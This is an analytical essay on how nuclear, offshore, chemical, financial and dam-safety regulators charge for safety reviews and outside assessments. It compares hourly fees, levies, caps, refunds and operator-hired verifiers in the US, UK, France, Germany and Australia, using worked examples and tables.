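The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover approximately its whole budget from fees, apart from activities that Congress has excluded. The budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $971.5 million. After $152.6 million of exclusions and some small adjustments, the industry has to pay $818.8 million. The NRC expects to collect $188.2 million of this, or 23%, by charging under Part 170 of its regulations for work it does for identifiable companies. Annual fees under Part 171 have to supply the other $630.6 million.

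Each of the 95 operating power reactors pays the same annual fee of $5,554,000, plus $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel and decommissioning. Owners can budget for these amounts because they don't depend on how many questions the NRC asks each owner. But the annual fee makes up whatever the charges for particular work do not cover. For 2026 the NRC expected to bill $15.5 million less for work on power reactors, partly because it had finished reviewing a small reactor from the company NuScale and had become quicker at renewing licences. Its budget for regulating power reactors rose over the same period, partly to pay for an office move. As a result, every operating reactor's annual fee went up by $235,000. Congress has capped the fee at its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, but that cap is $6.5 million, well above what reactors pay.

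A levy can vary between operators. The NRC sets annual fees for nuclear fuel plants by scoring each type on how much general regulatory effort it requires. A plant handling highly enriched uranium pays $5.8 million a year, while one that makes ordinary reactor fuel pays just under $2 million. For many small licences, the NRC charges a fixed application fee based on the average hours such applications took over five years. The fee is $1,500 for using uranium as shielding and $75,100 for a large industrial irradiator.

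Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, collects a safety case levy based on the type of facility, not on how long its staff spend reading each safety case. An operator therefore knows roughly what it will owe before it starts writing, and can ask the regulator questions without increasing its bill. Varying the levy by facility type makes it fairer between large and small installations, but an operator with a clear safety case still pays the same as one that submits a muddled safety case for a similar facility.

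Combining the two methods can reduce this trade-off. If the NRC moved all its overheads into annual fees, its hourly rate would fall from $337 to about $154. Applicants would still save money by writing clearly, but less than they do now, and existing licence holders would pay more.

Radov and his colleagues thought ONR's fees were significantly lower than American ones, but they attributed at least part of the difference to who does the analysis. Because American nuclear rules are more prescriptive, the American regulator does some work that a British operator must do and pay for itself. It is therefore hard to say which country's reviews are cheaper overall.

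### Reduced rates and caps in the United States

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, which took effect on 1 October 2025. The rate, now $154, covers the salaries and benefits of the NRC's reactor safety staff but none of the agency's overheads. It applies to reviewing an application and, until September 2030, to some earlier work. It would save an applicant $1.83 million on a 10,000-hour review. Congress excluded the overheads left out of the rate, $19.4 million this year, from the costs the NRC must recover, so taxpayers rather than other operators pay for the discount.

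Congress or the NRC has excluded other fee relief in the same way, including $13.7 million for exempt non-profit educational institutions and $10.4 million for small businesses. This is fairer to other fee-payers than the US drug-fee system, where waiving one company's fees raises everyone else's.

A lower rate helps new applicants but still leaves them exposed to the cost of a long review. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called on the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and enforce them with fee caps. The NRC published its final rule on the caps in June 2026, effective 1 October, and left the deadlines to a separate rule.

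The NRC first publishes a fee cap for each category of application. It calculates the cap from the hours and contract costs of past reviews, leaving out unusual cases and allowing for expected improvements in efficiency. When it accepts a complete application, it considers whether that application should need less work and, if so, sets a lower cap. The applicant pays for the hours and contractors the NRC actually uses, up to the cap. Applications accepted before October also get an individual cap.

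The NRC's fee cap does not cover discussions before the application or the check that the application is complete. The NRC said that applicants "will know in advance the maximum fees they could face", as Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reported, but this is true only of the capped stage. A company gets its individual cap only after the NRC has accepted its application. Until then, it knows only the maximum for its category, which may be the same for a tiny reactor as for a full-sized one. The NRC may also be tempted to push difficult questions into the earlier discussions, where it can still charge for every hour.

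The NRC can raise a cap only for what it calls "applicant failure", which means something that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that will lead to a long delay or a lot of extra work. A government shutdown, for example, does not count because no applicant can prevent one.

If a review goes over its cap for any other reason, the NRC has promised to finish it without charging the applicant or other licence holders, which in practice means using public money. The NRC says it can lawfully do this because it has the power to exclude activities from fee recovery. It considers such overruns unlikely, but it also plans to set individual caps as low as practicable, and more reviews will exceed their caps if those caps are close to the expected cost.

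Some commenters on the draft rule feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have less reason to respond quickly. The NRC disagreed, arguing that caps would encourage staff to find the important safety issues early and applicants to avoid causing delays. The caps are too new for evidence to settle this. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines had a higher rate of safety problems, which is a reason to take the critics seriously, though a fee cap exerts less pressure than a deadline. If the NRC adopts fixed deadlines, it intends to stop charging for a review once its deadline passes, even if the fees are still below the cap.

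The test for applicant failure also keeps the cap in place when a regulator most needs to exceed it. The NRC could raise the cap if an applicant overlooked a well-known fault, because the applicant would be to blame. But if the NRC's reviewers discovered a hazard that no diligent engineer would have foreseen, nobody would be to blame, and the NRC would have to investigate at public expense.

### One review under three methods

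A regulator that spends 400 hours on a safety case, at HSE's rate of £332 an hour, would charge the operator £132,800 for staff time. If it also hires an outside expert for £60,000 and passes on the bill at cost, as ONR does, the total charge is £192,800.

If the operator had submitted a muddled document with inconsistent drawings and the review had taken 600 hours, it would have cost £259,200. The table compares who pays in each case under an hourly fee, an equal levy on all 40 operators in the sector, and an hourly fee capped at £200,000, including the cost of the expert.

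| Method and length of review | Operator under review | Other 39 operators together | Regulator or taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee, 400 hours | £192,800 | £0 | £0 |
| Hourly fee, 600 hours | £259,200 | £0 | £0 |
| Levy, 400 hours | £4,820 | £187,980 | £0 |
| Levy, 600 hours | £6,480 | £252,720 | £0 |
| Capped fee, 400 hours | £192,800 | £0 | £0 |
| Capped fee, 600 hours | £200,000 | £0 | £59,200 |

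The table makes the levy look much cheaper than the hourly fee for the operator under review because it shows only one review, whereas a real levy has to cover all of them. If ten of the 40 operators submitted a 400-hour case each year, everyone would pay £48,200 a year. After four years each operator would have had one review and paid £192,800, the same as under the hourly fee, so for identical operators a levy changes only the timing of payments.

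The hourly fee gives an operator more reason than the levy does to put its documents in order. Suppose the operator with the muddled documents could have avoided the extra 200 hours by paying an engineer £20,000 to sort them out. Doing so would have cut its bill by £66,400 under the hourly fee, but by only £1,660 under the levy, because the other operators would have received the rest of the saving.

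The hourly fee is harder to defend when the delay is not the operator's fault. If the regulator took 600 hours because it assigned a trainee or changed reviewers halfway through, the operator would still owe £259,200 unless it could show that the extra cost was unreasonable.

With the cap, the operator pays the same as under the plain hourly fee for about the first 422 hours of review. After that, the regulator earns nothing for further work. If the operator caused the confusion, an American-style rule would let the regulator raise the cap. Otherwise, the regulator must find up to £59,200 elsewhere or stop early, and the people who want to stop early may also be deciding whether the remaining questions matter.

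Because the expert's fee counts towards the cap, a manager may also be tempted to cancel the expert, which frees enough money for about 180 more hours of staff time. Capping only the staff time and passing on the expert's bill separately can prevent this, but the operator then no longer knows the most it could have to pay.

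## Ordering an outside assessment when the regulator is not satisfied

A regulator can spend 600 hours reviewing a safety case and still not be satisfied with it. Suppose the inspectors reviewing the platform operator's safety case suspect that the shutdown valve and the ventilation fans share a power supply, but nobody on the regulator's staff can work out how much that matters. More hours from the same inspectors won't answer that question, however the regulator bills for them.

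A regulator that is not satisfied with a safety case has four options. It can refuse the case, which costs it little but may block a sound design that the operator explained badly. It can ask the operator for more work, which is usually the cheapest option and the obvious first step, though the people who missed the problem may also write the second analysis. It can hire an expert itself and bill the operator, as ONR routinely does. Or it can make the operator commission an outside expert and hand over the report.

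A regulator can require an outside assessment, called an ordered assessment here, when the operator's own analysis has not satisfied it or warrants special checking. This can happen under either of the last two options, and the operator normally pays in both cases. An expert hired by the regulator answers to the regulator, while one hired by the operator has a contract with the company whose work they are criticising.

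The table lists five laws that give regulators one or both of these powers. Two apply outside high-hazard industry, to British financial firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and to online platforms regulated by Ofcom.

| Law | Trigger | Who chooses the expert | Who pays | Who receives the report | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: Environment Code, article L.181-13 | The project's dangers are of particular importance and parts of the file need special checks | Applicant, with the authority's agreement | Applicant | The authority, through the applicant | Administrative court, which can replace the decision with its own |
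| Germany: Atomic Energy Act, sections 20 and 21 | None needed | Authority | Applicant, up to a reasonable amount | Authority | Administrative court; usually only the bill can be contested separately from the final decision |
| United States: 40 CFR Part 68, under the 2024 rule | A serious accident, or conditions that could lead to a release | Operator, subject to tests of competence and independence | Operator | Operator, including its board's audit committee | Written objection to the agency, then an appeal within it |
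| UK finance: Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 166 | The regulator wants a report on a matter about which it could demand information | FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval | Firm | FCA | Judicial review |
| UK online safety: Online Safety Act 2023, section 104 | A possible breach, or a risk of one | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | Company | Ofcom | Judicial review |

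### France and Germany

In France, the prefect, who represents the state in each department, authorises hazardous installations such as refineries. The prefect can order a *tierce expertise*, or third-party assessment, while examining an application or after granting it. The assessor checks only the parts of the file that need it, such as a chemical works' model of how a chlorine cloud would spread.

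In France, the prefect can order an outside assessment because a project is dangerous, even if the applicant's analysis is excellent. *Amendement n° 571*, proposed by Menache and the other National Rally deputies, would have added a second ground for an order, that the studies or protective measures were manifestly insufficient. It would also have turned the prefect's power into a duty and let any interested third party ask for an assessment. The bill it sought to amend was meant to speed up renewable energy, and an opponent of a wind farm could have used the amendment to seek an assessment at the developer's expense. The National Assembly rejected it.

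The applicant and the prefect must agree on the expert, so each has a veto, and the article provides no way to resolve a disagreement. This hardly matters before authorisation, because the applicant can't start without a permit and so has a strong reason to agree quickly. Once the plant is running, a long dispute over the choice of expert harms the operator much less.

French legislators have also questioned the funding. Gaillard and Le Dissez (2016), in *Amendement n° CD39*, tried to delete a similar power that a biodiversity bill would have added elsewhere in the code. They objected that the bill didn't define an independent body, that having the applicant pay didn't guarantee an independent opinion, and that the opinion's legal weight was unspecified. They later withdrew the amendment. The third objection matters to applicants because anyone who pays for a favourable report will want to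 know whether the authority can ignore it.

Section 20 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the *Atomgesetz* (1959), lets nuclear authorities call in an expert in any licensing or supervisory procedure, without a special reason. Under section 21, the authority recovers the expert's fee from the applicant as an expense, but only as far as the amount is reasonable given the knowledge required and the difficulty of the work. An applicant can therefore dispute the size of the fee much more easily than the need for an expert. The 2023 licence for a radioactive-waste store, *Genehmigungsbescheid LasmA*, has one section on the experts the authority brought in and another on costs.

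Some German states simplified payment by having applicants pay the experts directly. When members of the Bundestag asked about this in the late 1980s, the federal government replied that the nuclear authority remained the client and still received the report. It named Bavaria, Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg as states that did this, and said the Bavarian arrangement had given no cause for complaint. That assurance came from the Bavarian ministry that had agreed the arrangement with the applicants. Direct payment leaves the important powers with the authority but gives the applicant a little influence, because a company can query an invoice or pay late while the expert is still writing.

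### The American audit rule that has never taken effect

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates about a dozen kinds of industry that hold dangerous quantities of listed chemicals, from refineries to food manufacturers. Part 68 of its regulations requires each plant to run a risk management programme and file a plan. The EPA does not have to approve the plan before the plant starts, so it can't refuse a plan the way HSE can refuse a safety case. Plants must audit their compliance at least every three years and may use their own staff to do it.

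The 2024 rule would make the next audit a third-party audit in two main situations: after an accident that caused deaths, injuries, evacuations or significant damage, or when the regulator finds that conditions at the plant could lead to a release. In the second situation, the regulator must first explain its preliminary finding in writing. The operator has 30 days to respond, and another 30 to appeal once the finding becomes final. Of the five laws in the table, this one gives the operator the clearest chance to object before spending any money.

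The regulator gets much less from the audit itself. The operator hires the auditor, receives the report and decides how to respond to each finding. The operator must give the report to its board's audit committee but does not automatically send it to the EPA. Even a regulator that ordered the audit because it had doubts about the plant has to request the report.

No plant has yet had to commission an audit under this duty. The EPA first adopted it in 2017, but according to the agency, key provisions of that rule were paused and most never took effect. The EPA repealed the audit requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2024 with a deadline of May 2027. Each rule has drawn lawsuits, most of which are still pending but dormant, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

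In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut the requirement back again. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes two options: dropping the 2024 audit duty, or keeping it only for plants that have two accidents within five years. On that description, neither option would let the EPA use the rule to order an audit for dangerous conditions alone, before any accident. The agency says it would still require audits through enforcement cases and settlements.

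The EPA justified the wider proposal partly by saying it wanted to remove burdens where no specific data showed that the current standards would reduce accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the audits, since no plant has carried one out under the rule. The potential savings from the audits are also small. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole proposal would save companies roughly $235 million to $240 million a year, of which third-party audits account for between $1.9 million and $7.5 million. Most of the savings would come from no longer requiring plants to study and adopt safer technologies.

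The consultation had drawn about 31,000 comments when it closed in May, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule in late 2026. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the campaign group Earthjustice, still described the changes as a proposal on 24 September. The 2024 text therefore remains the law, and a plant manager preparing for May 2027 doesn't know whether the duty will still exist by then.

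### Skilled persons in finance and online safety

British financial regulators have more experience of ordering assessments. If the FCA is worried about how a bank screens for money laundering, for example, it can require a report from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accountancy or law firm. The FCA decides the scope of every review and the regulated firm always pays. The FCA used the power 31 times in the 2025/26 financial year, most often over financial crime, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. The regulated firm appointed the skilled person in 26 of those cases and the FCA in the other five. Eleven skilled-person firms carried out all the reviews.

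The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million each on average. That average is a poor guide to what a small firm will pay. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) shows that three of the completed reviews, at two insurers and an insurance intermediary, cost about £625,000 altogether, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million.

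The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms and ordered 31 reviews, so it does not seem to use the power casually, even though someone else pays for the reviews. But a regulator that pays nothing may still make a review too broad, for example by asking the skilled person to look at ten years of transactions when two would do. The published totals do not show whether this happens.

The firm has little protection if it does. It can discuss the scope with the FCA beforehand, but it cannot appeal to a tribunal against the requirement. It would have to seek judicial review, in which a court asks whether the FCA acted lawfully and reasonably. A judge is unlikely to decide that two years of transactions would have been enough.

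Parliament gave Ofcom a similar power over online platforms in 2023. Ofcom can use it to investigate a possible breach of a platform's safety duties, or to understand the risk of a breach and how to reduce it. The platform must pay the skilled person directly, even if Ofcom made the appointment, and the skilled person can recover an unpaid fee through the courts.

Ofcom can usually choose whether to appoint a skilled person, but it must appoint one and obtain a report before it can require a platform to use particular technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The platform pays for this report too, although the main purpose may be to help Ofcom decide whether its own order would be justified. That makes it harder to argue that the platform caused the cost by submitting a poor analysis.

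### Fee for Intervention

Most British employers don't pay for ordinary workplace inspections. But since 2012, HSE has charged for an inspector's time if the inspector finds a material breach, which is a breach of health and safety law serious enough that the employer should be told in writing. This scheme, Fee for Intervention, covers the time from the start of the visit until the inspector has finished dealing with the breach. Charging the company only if the regulator's suspicion turns out to be right is an idea that often comes up for ordered assessments, and the scheme is a practical test of it, although it doesn't involve an outside expert.

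The scheme is appealing because only factories that break the law cover the cost of putting things right. But whether HSE gets paid depends on its inspector's opinion. If a visit and its paperwork take seven hours, HSE collects £1,316 at the current rate for a material breach and nothing for a minor one. Martin Temple, who reviewed HSE for the government in 2014, thought ministers should phase the scheme out unless they could break the link between what he called "fines" and HSE's funding, or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

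HSE also used to judge the disputes. A senior HSE manager considered an employer's complaint first, and if the employer complained again, the case went to a panel of HSE staff with one independent member. OCS Group, a facilities management company, challenged this in the High Court on the ground that HSE was prosecutor, judge and jury. The court allowed the case to proceed in 2016, and HSE settled it early the next year. Since September 2017, disputes have gone to an independent panel, chaired by a lawyer, with two other members who have practical experience of managing health and safety. An employer that wins gets its money back, while one that loses also pays for the time HSE spent on the dispute.

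The new panel gave decisions about disputed breaches to people whose employer doesn't receive the money, though HSE still had the same reason to find breaches. The dispute procedures for offshore and nuclear fees don't offer this separation.

### Should the applicant pay?

The main argument for charging the applicant is that its analysis was incomplete. If the applicant had explained in its safety case what happens when the shared power supply fails, the regulator would not have needed an outside electrical engineer. The applicant also knows its own design best, so it can usually fill such a gap more cheaply than anyone else, and it will do so more often if it must otherwise pay for an outside assessment.

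Suppose an applicant could spend £100,000 on extra analysis before submitting its safety case, and that this would cut the chance of the regulator ordering a £600,000 assessment from 40% to 15%. If the applicant has to pay for the assessment, the analysis reduces its expected assessment bill from £240,000 to £90,000. After paying for the analysis, it is £50,000 better off on average.

If taxpayers pay for the assessment, the extra analysis saves the applicant nothing. The applicant therefore keeps its £100,000, and the expected cost to taxpayers is £150,000 higher than if it had done the analysis.

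This calculation leaves out delay. If the assessment holds up production by two months, and each month is worth £500,000 to the applicant, cutting the chance of an order by 25 percentage points saves it another £250,000, whoever pays the expert. An oil company in that position would do the extra analysis anyway. The incentive argument therefore matters most when an order causes no delay, such as when a French prefect orders an assessment of a plant that is already running or the FCA orders a review of an operating bank.

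Delay does not affect the argument from fairness, but that argument depends on where the gap is. The first company to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea may have to explain how an escaping cloud of it would behave around a platform. If the company's analysis uses the best available methods and HSE still can't judge it, some of the missing knowledge is HSE's, and the company could not have reduced the bill by writing more clearly. Part of the outside expert's work will be developing a method that HSE can use for the next five applicants. Charging all of that work to the first company would repeat the problem that hourly fees create for new designs.

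A better arrangement would split the bill by the kind of work. If £200,000 of the £600,000 goes on a method for assessing any carbon dioxide platform, the sector could pay for that through a levy, or taxpayers could. The applicant would pay the remaining £400,000 for applying the method to its own platform. It is better to decide where to draw the line between the two kinds of work before the expert starts, when neither side knows how much each part will cost.

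The remaining complaint is that the applicant must pay even when the assessment proves it right. For example, an outside expert might spend six months on a safety case that the regulator doubted and conclude that the platform is safe, and the applicant would still owe £600,000. This seems unjust if the original document already answered the regulator's question. It seems much less unjust if nobody could have known from the document that the platform was safe, because the applicant bears the burden of proof.

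### The regulator's opposite temptation

Charging the applicant gives it a reason to prevent unnecessary assessments, but takes that reason away from the regulator. Because the regulator pays nothing, it has reason to order an assessment even when the assessment will probably find nothing. The official who orders it will not be asked about the £600,000 if there is no accident, and he can show that he brought in an expert if the platform later explodes.

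Suppose a regulator has a serious doubt about one safety case and a faint doubt about another. An outside assessment would have a 30% chance of finding a fault in the first and a 1% chance in the second. Each assessment costs £600,000, and finding and correcting a fault in either case would prevent £10 million of expected harm. The first assessment would prevent an average of £3 million of harm and the second £100,000, so the regulator should order only the first.

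If the applicant pays, the regulator may order both assessments, and the second wastes £500,000. If the regulator has to pay from its own budget and has only £500,000 left for the year, it can order neither, and society loses the first assessment's net benefit of £2.4 million.

With these numbers, missing the useful assessment does nearly five times as much damage as ordering the useless one. That favours charging the applicant where an undetected fault could be catastrophic. If a fault would do only £1 million of harm, the assessment based on a serious doubt would be worth £300,000, half its cost. A regulator that didn't have to pay would order both assessments, though neither would be worth its cost. The regulator therefore needs a stronger incentive to limit the assessments it orders when the hazard is smaller.

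### Caps, reasons, appeals and refunds

Several remedies might restrain the regulator or protect the applicant, but some also remove the applicant's reason to do the extra analysis. The next table applies them to the earlier example, in which spending £100,000 cuts the chance of an order by 25 percentage points.

| Who pays for a £600,000 assessment | Applicant's share | Expected saving from extra analysis | Applicant's net gain or loss |
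|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant pays everything | £600,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 gain |
| Regulator pays a quarter | £450,000 | £112,500 | £12,500 gain |
| Applicant pays up to a cap of £400,000 | £400,000 | £100,000 | None |
| Applicant and taxpayer pay half each | £300,000 | £75,000 | £25,000 loss |
| Applicant pays, with a full refund if the expert upholds its case | £600,000 or nothing | As little as £0 | Up to £100,000 loss |
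| Taxpayer pays everything | £0 | £0 | £100,000 loss |

A cost cap protects a small company from ruin, but a cap below £400,000 would make the extra analysis a bad investment. As with the NRC's caps, the money may also run out just as the expert finds something alarming. A safer rule would require an estimate at the start and a written explanation whenever the regulator wants to exceed it. This would give the applicant some protection against a growing scope while still letting the expert finish.

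Written reasons are the cheapest remedy, particularly if the regulator gives them before the order becomes final, as the American rule requires. The applicant then learns what is missing and may be able to supply it. Suppose the applicant waits for that notice before doing the £100,000 of extra analysis, and the analysis is just as effective at that stage. The applicant then has to do the analysis in only 40% of cases, so the expected cost falls to £40,000 while the expected saving is still £150,000.

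Giving notice can also encourage applicants to submit a thin safety case and let the regulator tell them what to add. An hourly fee for the regulator's own time discourages this more than a levy does.

Appeals are only useful if they are quick and the people hearing them can judge the technical question. An applicant waiting to start production will usually pay £600,000 rather than spend a year in court, so a right of appeal to a court may protect it very little. An operator whose plant is already running, by contrast, may appeal because doing so postpones an assessment that could shut the plant down. To deal with both problems, the assessment should go ahead, and an independent panel like the one that now hears disputes over Fee for Intervention should hear any dispute about the money afterwards. An appeal against the order itself could then be limited to a few weeks.

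Refunding applicants whose safety cases the expert upholds has the worst effect on incentives of any remedy, though it seems the fairest. Of every 100 applicants who skip the extra analysis, 40 receive an order. Suppose that 30 of these have sound designs and 10 have real faults, and that the extra analysis would have spared 25 of the 30 an order by explaining their designs properly. With a full refund, those 25 would get their money back anyway, so the extra analysis would save them nothing. It would still have some value for an applicant that found a real fault while doing the work and corrected it before submitting.

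A refund rule also gives the regulator a £600,000 stake in the outcome of the assessment. The expert's report will probably contain some criticism, and the regulator will want to treat that criticism as proof that it was right to worry. Fee for Intervention has the same problem, but with much smaller sums.

The refund should instead depend on whether the original safety case was good enough. An independent panel would review the documents the regulator had when it made the order and decide whether a competent reviewer would have needed outside help. If not, the applicant would get its money back, even if the expert found a fault that nobody had suspected. An applicant with a safe platform but an unintelligible safety case would pay for the assessment. Applicants would still have a reason to do the extra analysis, because it makes an order less likely and a refund more likely if one is made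 anyway.

A simpler way to restrain the regulator is to make it pay a quarter of the cost of each assessment. In the example of the two safety cases, its share would be £150,000, so it would have reason to order the assessment worth £3 million and skip the one worth £100,000. Its remaining £500,000 would cover three such shares. The applicant would still gain slightly by doing the extra analysis. The budget for these shares has to be separate from the one that pays for inspectors, or a manager short of staff will order fewer assessments to save money.

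## Letting the operator hire the verifier

A regulator orders an outside assessment when something about a safety case worries it. In some industries, the operator must hire a verifier even if no one has doubts. The operator usually contracts with the verifier directly, as Ash Energy did, and may choose someone agreeable. Several regulators accept that risk and limit it in different ways.

### Why regulators leave the hiring to operators

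Reading a safety case doesn't show whether the equipment matches the document. In guidance on an earlier version of the British offshore regulations, HSE told its inspectors that accepting a safety case involves no verification and does not mean that the installation is safe. HSE bases its decision on what the operator has written, so somebody else has to check whether the shutdown valve on the deck is the one described in the safety case, and whether it closes.

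Verifying a platform takes a lot of work over several decades. A verifier may review drawings while engineers are still designing the platform, watch tests in the construction yard and come back regularly until the platform leaves the site. A regulator that did all this itself would need specialists in welding, gas detection, software and ship stability, and some of them would have little to do when nobody was building. A private firm can move the same people between operators and countries.

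Another argument for making the operator arrange the checking is that it keeps the duty with the company that can fix what the verifier finds. If a government inspector certified every valve, an operator might reasonably stop worrying about them.

Britain's earlier system shows that operators can pay for checking while the regulator controls who does it. Potter and Holroyd (2017), in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*, report that the government introduced certification in 1971 after the loss of the Sea Gem, a gas exploration rig in the North Sea. The Department of Energy appointed and audited six certifying authorities, and each operator chose one and paid it. When verification replaced certification, operators still chose and paid the verifier, but they also became responsible for making sure it was competent.

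The new law did not bring in many new firms. Potter and Holroyd, who both worked for HSE, counted four main verifiers of operating installations in 2017, all of them former certifying authorities. Mergers and market forces had removed the others. Operators therefore have little choice, which may protect a verifier that gives bad news, but each firm also depends on a few large clients.

### British verification schemes

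*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* leave most of the detail to the operator but fix the order of events. For a production platform, the operator must do the following before it finishes the design:

1. It lists the platform's safety-critical equipment.
2. It invites a verifier to comment on the list, and keeps a note of any reservation.
3. It draws up a written scheme of examination with the verifier, or has the verifier draw it up, and again notes any reservation.

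The operator must take appropriate action on the verifier's findings and record what it did. Under the 2015 Regulations, the scheme must also set out how the operator selects its verifier, how often examinations happen and how findings reach a suitable level of management. HSE sees a description of the scheme in the safety case.

The notes of reservations are a clever part of the 2015 Regulations. Suppose Ash Energy's verifier thinks the ventilation fans belong on the list of critical equipment and Ash disagrees. Ash can leave them off, but it has to record the disagreement, and an HSE inspector can ask to see the record. The inspector can therefore find out about a refusal to widen the scope, which in the original example happened in an email between two companies.

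After the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union required safety cases to include what amounts to a statement that the safety-critical equipment is suitable and that the operator has considered the verifier's comments. According to Potter and Holroyd, a formal letter of reservation could therefore count as a significant change to the safety case, requiring the operator to resubmit it.

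Independence rules bar verifiers from reviewing their own work, but HSE's older guidance lets one company both examine a part and then repair it, as long as different people do the two jobs and the company has robust systems for keeping both jobs objective. A verification firm can therefore earn money by repairing the faults it finds. This gives it a reason to find more of them, but it can also come to value the repair contract more than the examination.

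HSE tested how well the schemes worked in a pilot project. Specialists chose two or three issues on an installation that could lead to a very serious accident, and traced each one from the safety case, through the equipment meant to prevent the accident, to the verifier's work. Potter and Holroyd concluded that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date understanding of how the hazards in the safety case related to the equipment they were examining. A verifier who lacks this understanding may be unable to tell whether the operator's list is complete, even after testing every item on it.

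They illustrate the danger with the Interocean 2, a drilling rig that sank under tow at around the time of the Piper Alpha disaster. The assessment of whether it would stay afloat when damaged used generic assumptions about a collision with a ship. But the towline failed, cargo shifted and sheared off vents on the deck, and water could enter a very large space in the middle of the rig. Checking the collision calculation more carefully would not have helped, because someone needed to consider how else water could get in.

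### Australian validation

Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, takes more control of the scope. The offshore safety regulations (Australian Government, 2024) provide for validation, which is a written statement by an independent validator on the design, construction and installation of a new facility or of a significant change to an existing one. NOPSEMA (2025) limits validation to safety-critical hardware, firmware and software, so the validator does not judge the operator's procedures or crew training.

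NOPSEMA's policy is to request a validation whenever the regulations allow it. *The Offshore Safety Regulations* (Baker, 2014), a set of slides from the verification firm Lloyd's Register, describes how an operator prepared for one under the previous regulations. The operator identified the accidents that could kill several people, then the equipment that would prevent or limit them, and then the technical standard each piece of equipment had to meet. It then appointed a validator and prepared a document setting out the scope.

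The operator still drafts the scope, but NOPSEMA has to agree to it. NOPSEMA expects the operator to show that it selected the safety-critical systems systematically and to name the standard that applies to each. It also considers how the operator chose the validator and what evidence there is that the validator is independent and competent. An operator that wanted to leave out the ventilation fans would have to persuade the regulator as well as the validator.

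The timing gives NOPSEMA leverage. Once it has requested a validation, the operator cannot submit its safety case until the two have agreed the scope, according to NOPSEMA's *OPGGS Regulations*. Arguing about the scope therefore delays the operator's own submission. After a new safety case is submitted, NOPSEMA has 90 days to respond, and it can accept the safety case only if the validation arrives before the assessment period ends.

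This arrangement is weaker later in a facility's life. A British scheme continues for as long as the installation operates, whereas Australian validation covers only new facilities and significant changes. NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Lifecycle Management* even allows a validation scope with no items in some circumstances. Once the facility is running, the operator's own maintenance crew and NOPSEMA's inspectors are responsible for checking, for example, whether the shutdown valve still closes after ten years in salt air.

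### American dam inspections

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses non-federal hydropower dams in the United States, exercises the most control over who does the checking. Its rules in eCFR's *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022), better known as Part 12D, cover licensed dams more than 10 metres high, those that hold back more than 2.5 million cubic metres of water, and others whose failure would be especially dangerous. The owner arranges the inspection, which FERC describes as additional to its own staff's inspections. Part 12D contains no rule on fees, so the owner pays the consultant like any other contractor.

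An independent consultant must be a licensed engineer with at least ten years' experience of designing, building and investigating dams. The consultant cannot be an employee of the owner or its affiliates, or have been one in the previous two years, and cannot have acted as their agent. Other members of the team must meet the same independence requirements. Someone who worked on an earlier study of the dam may join the team, but the owner must show that nobody will review their own work.

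At least 180 days before the inspection, the owner sends FERC a plan that names the team and describes its experience. The inspection cannot start until FERC's director of dam safety has approved the team in writing. The director can reject a well-qualified consultant for good cause, for instance because FERC rejected one of that consultant's reports in the past five years. A consultant who writes a weak report to please one owner therefore risks being turned down for other owners' inspections as well.

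FERC also checks that the team has done its reading by requiring a preliminary report at least 30 days before the team visits the dam. If the report doesn't clearly show that the team is ready, FERC can postpone the inspection, and the postponement doesn't excuse the dam's owner for missing its own deadline. The owner therefore has a reason to hire people who prepare properly.

The dam gets a comprehensive assessment every ten years and a simpler inspection about halfway between. For the comprehensive one, the team reviews the original drawings and the calculations the owner relies on. If it cannot review a calculation, or disagrees with one, it has to recommend that the owner redo the analysis. It must also take part in a potential failure mode analysis, in which engineers work out step by step how the dam could fail. FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) records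 that owners had carried out more than a thousand of these since 2003, when FERC began requiring them.

Even so, this system missed a serious fault at Oroville Dam in California. Consultants approved by FERC had inspected the dam several times under Part 12D before its main spillway broke up in February 2017, and the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave their homes. The independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that reviewers had relied too much on looking at the spillway and had not properly compared its original design and construction with modern practice. The comprehensive assessment in the current rules is partly a response to that criticism.

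The report lists everyone who took part, records any disagreement between the consultants and includes a signed statement that its conclusions are independent of the owner. The owner files it with FERC and has 60 days to submit a plan for addressing the recommendations. The owner can propose to do nothing, but only with a full technical justification, and FERC can change the plan.

The owner still submits the report to FERC and is responsible for making sure the report meets the rules, so it has a legitimate reason to read a draft. Part 12D does not forbid the owner to ask for changes. A consultant who finds an emergency must tell the owner at once, and the owner must tell FERC. Requiring the consultant to tell both at the same time would add almost no burden and would remove the danger that the owner delays.

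### What the three laws demand

| | British verification | Australian validation | American dam inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | From design until the installation leaves the site | New facilities and significant changes | Every five years, with a fuller assessment every ten |
| Who picks the verifier | Operator | Operator | Owner |
| What the regulator approves | The safety case, which describes the scheme | The scope, after considering the choice of validator | The team, in writing and in advance |
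| Independence | No review of its own work; sufficient separation from the operator's management | Operator supplies evidence | Not an employee within two years; not an agent; no review of own work |
| Competence | Enough technical competence for the job, with adequate staff | Operator supplies evidence | Licensed engineer with ten years' experience, plus suitable specialists |
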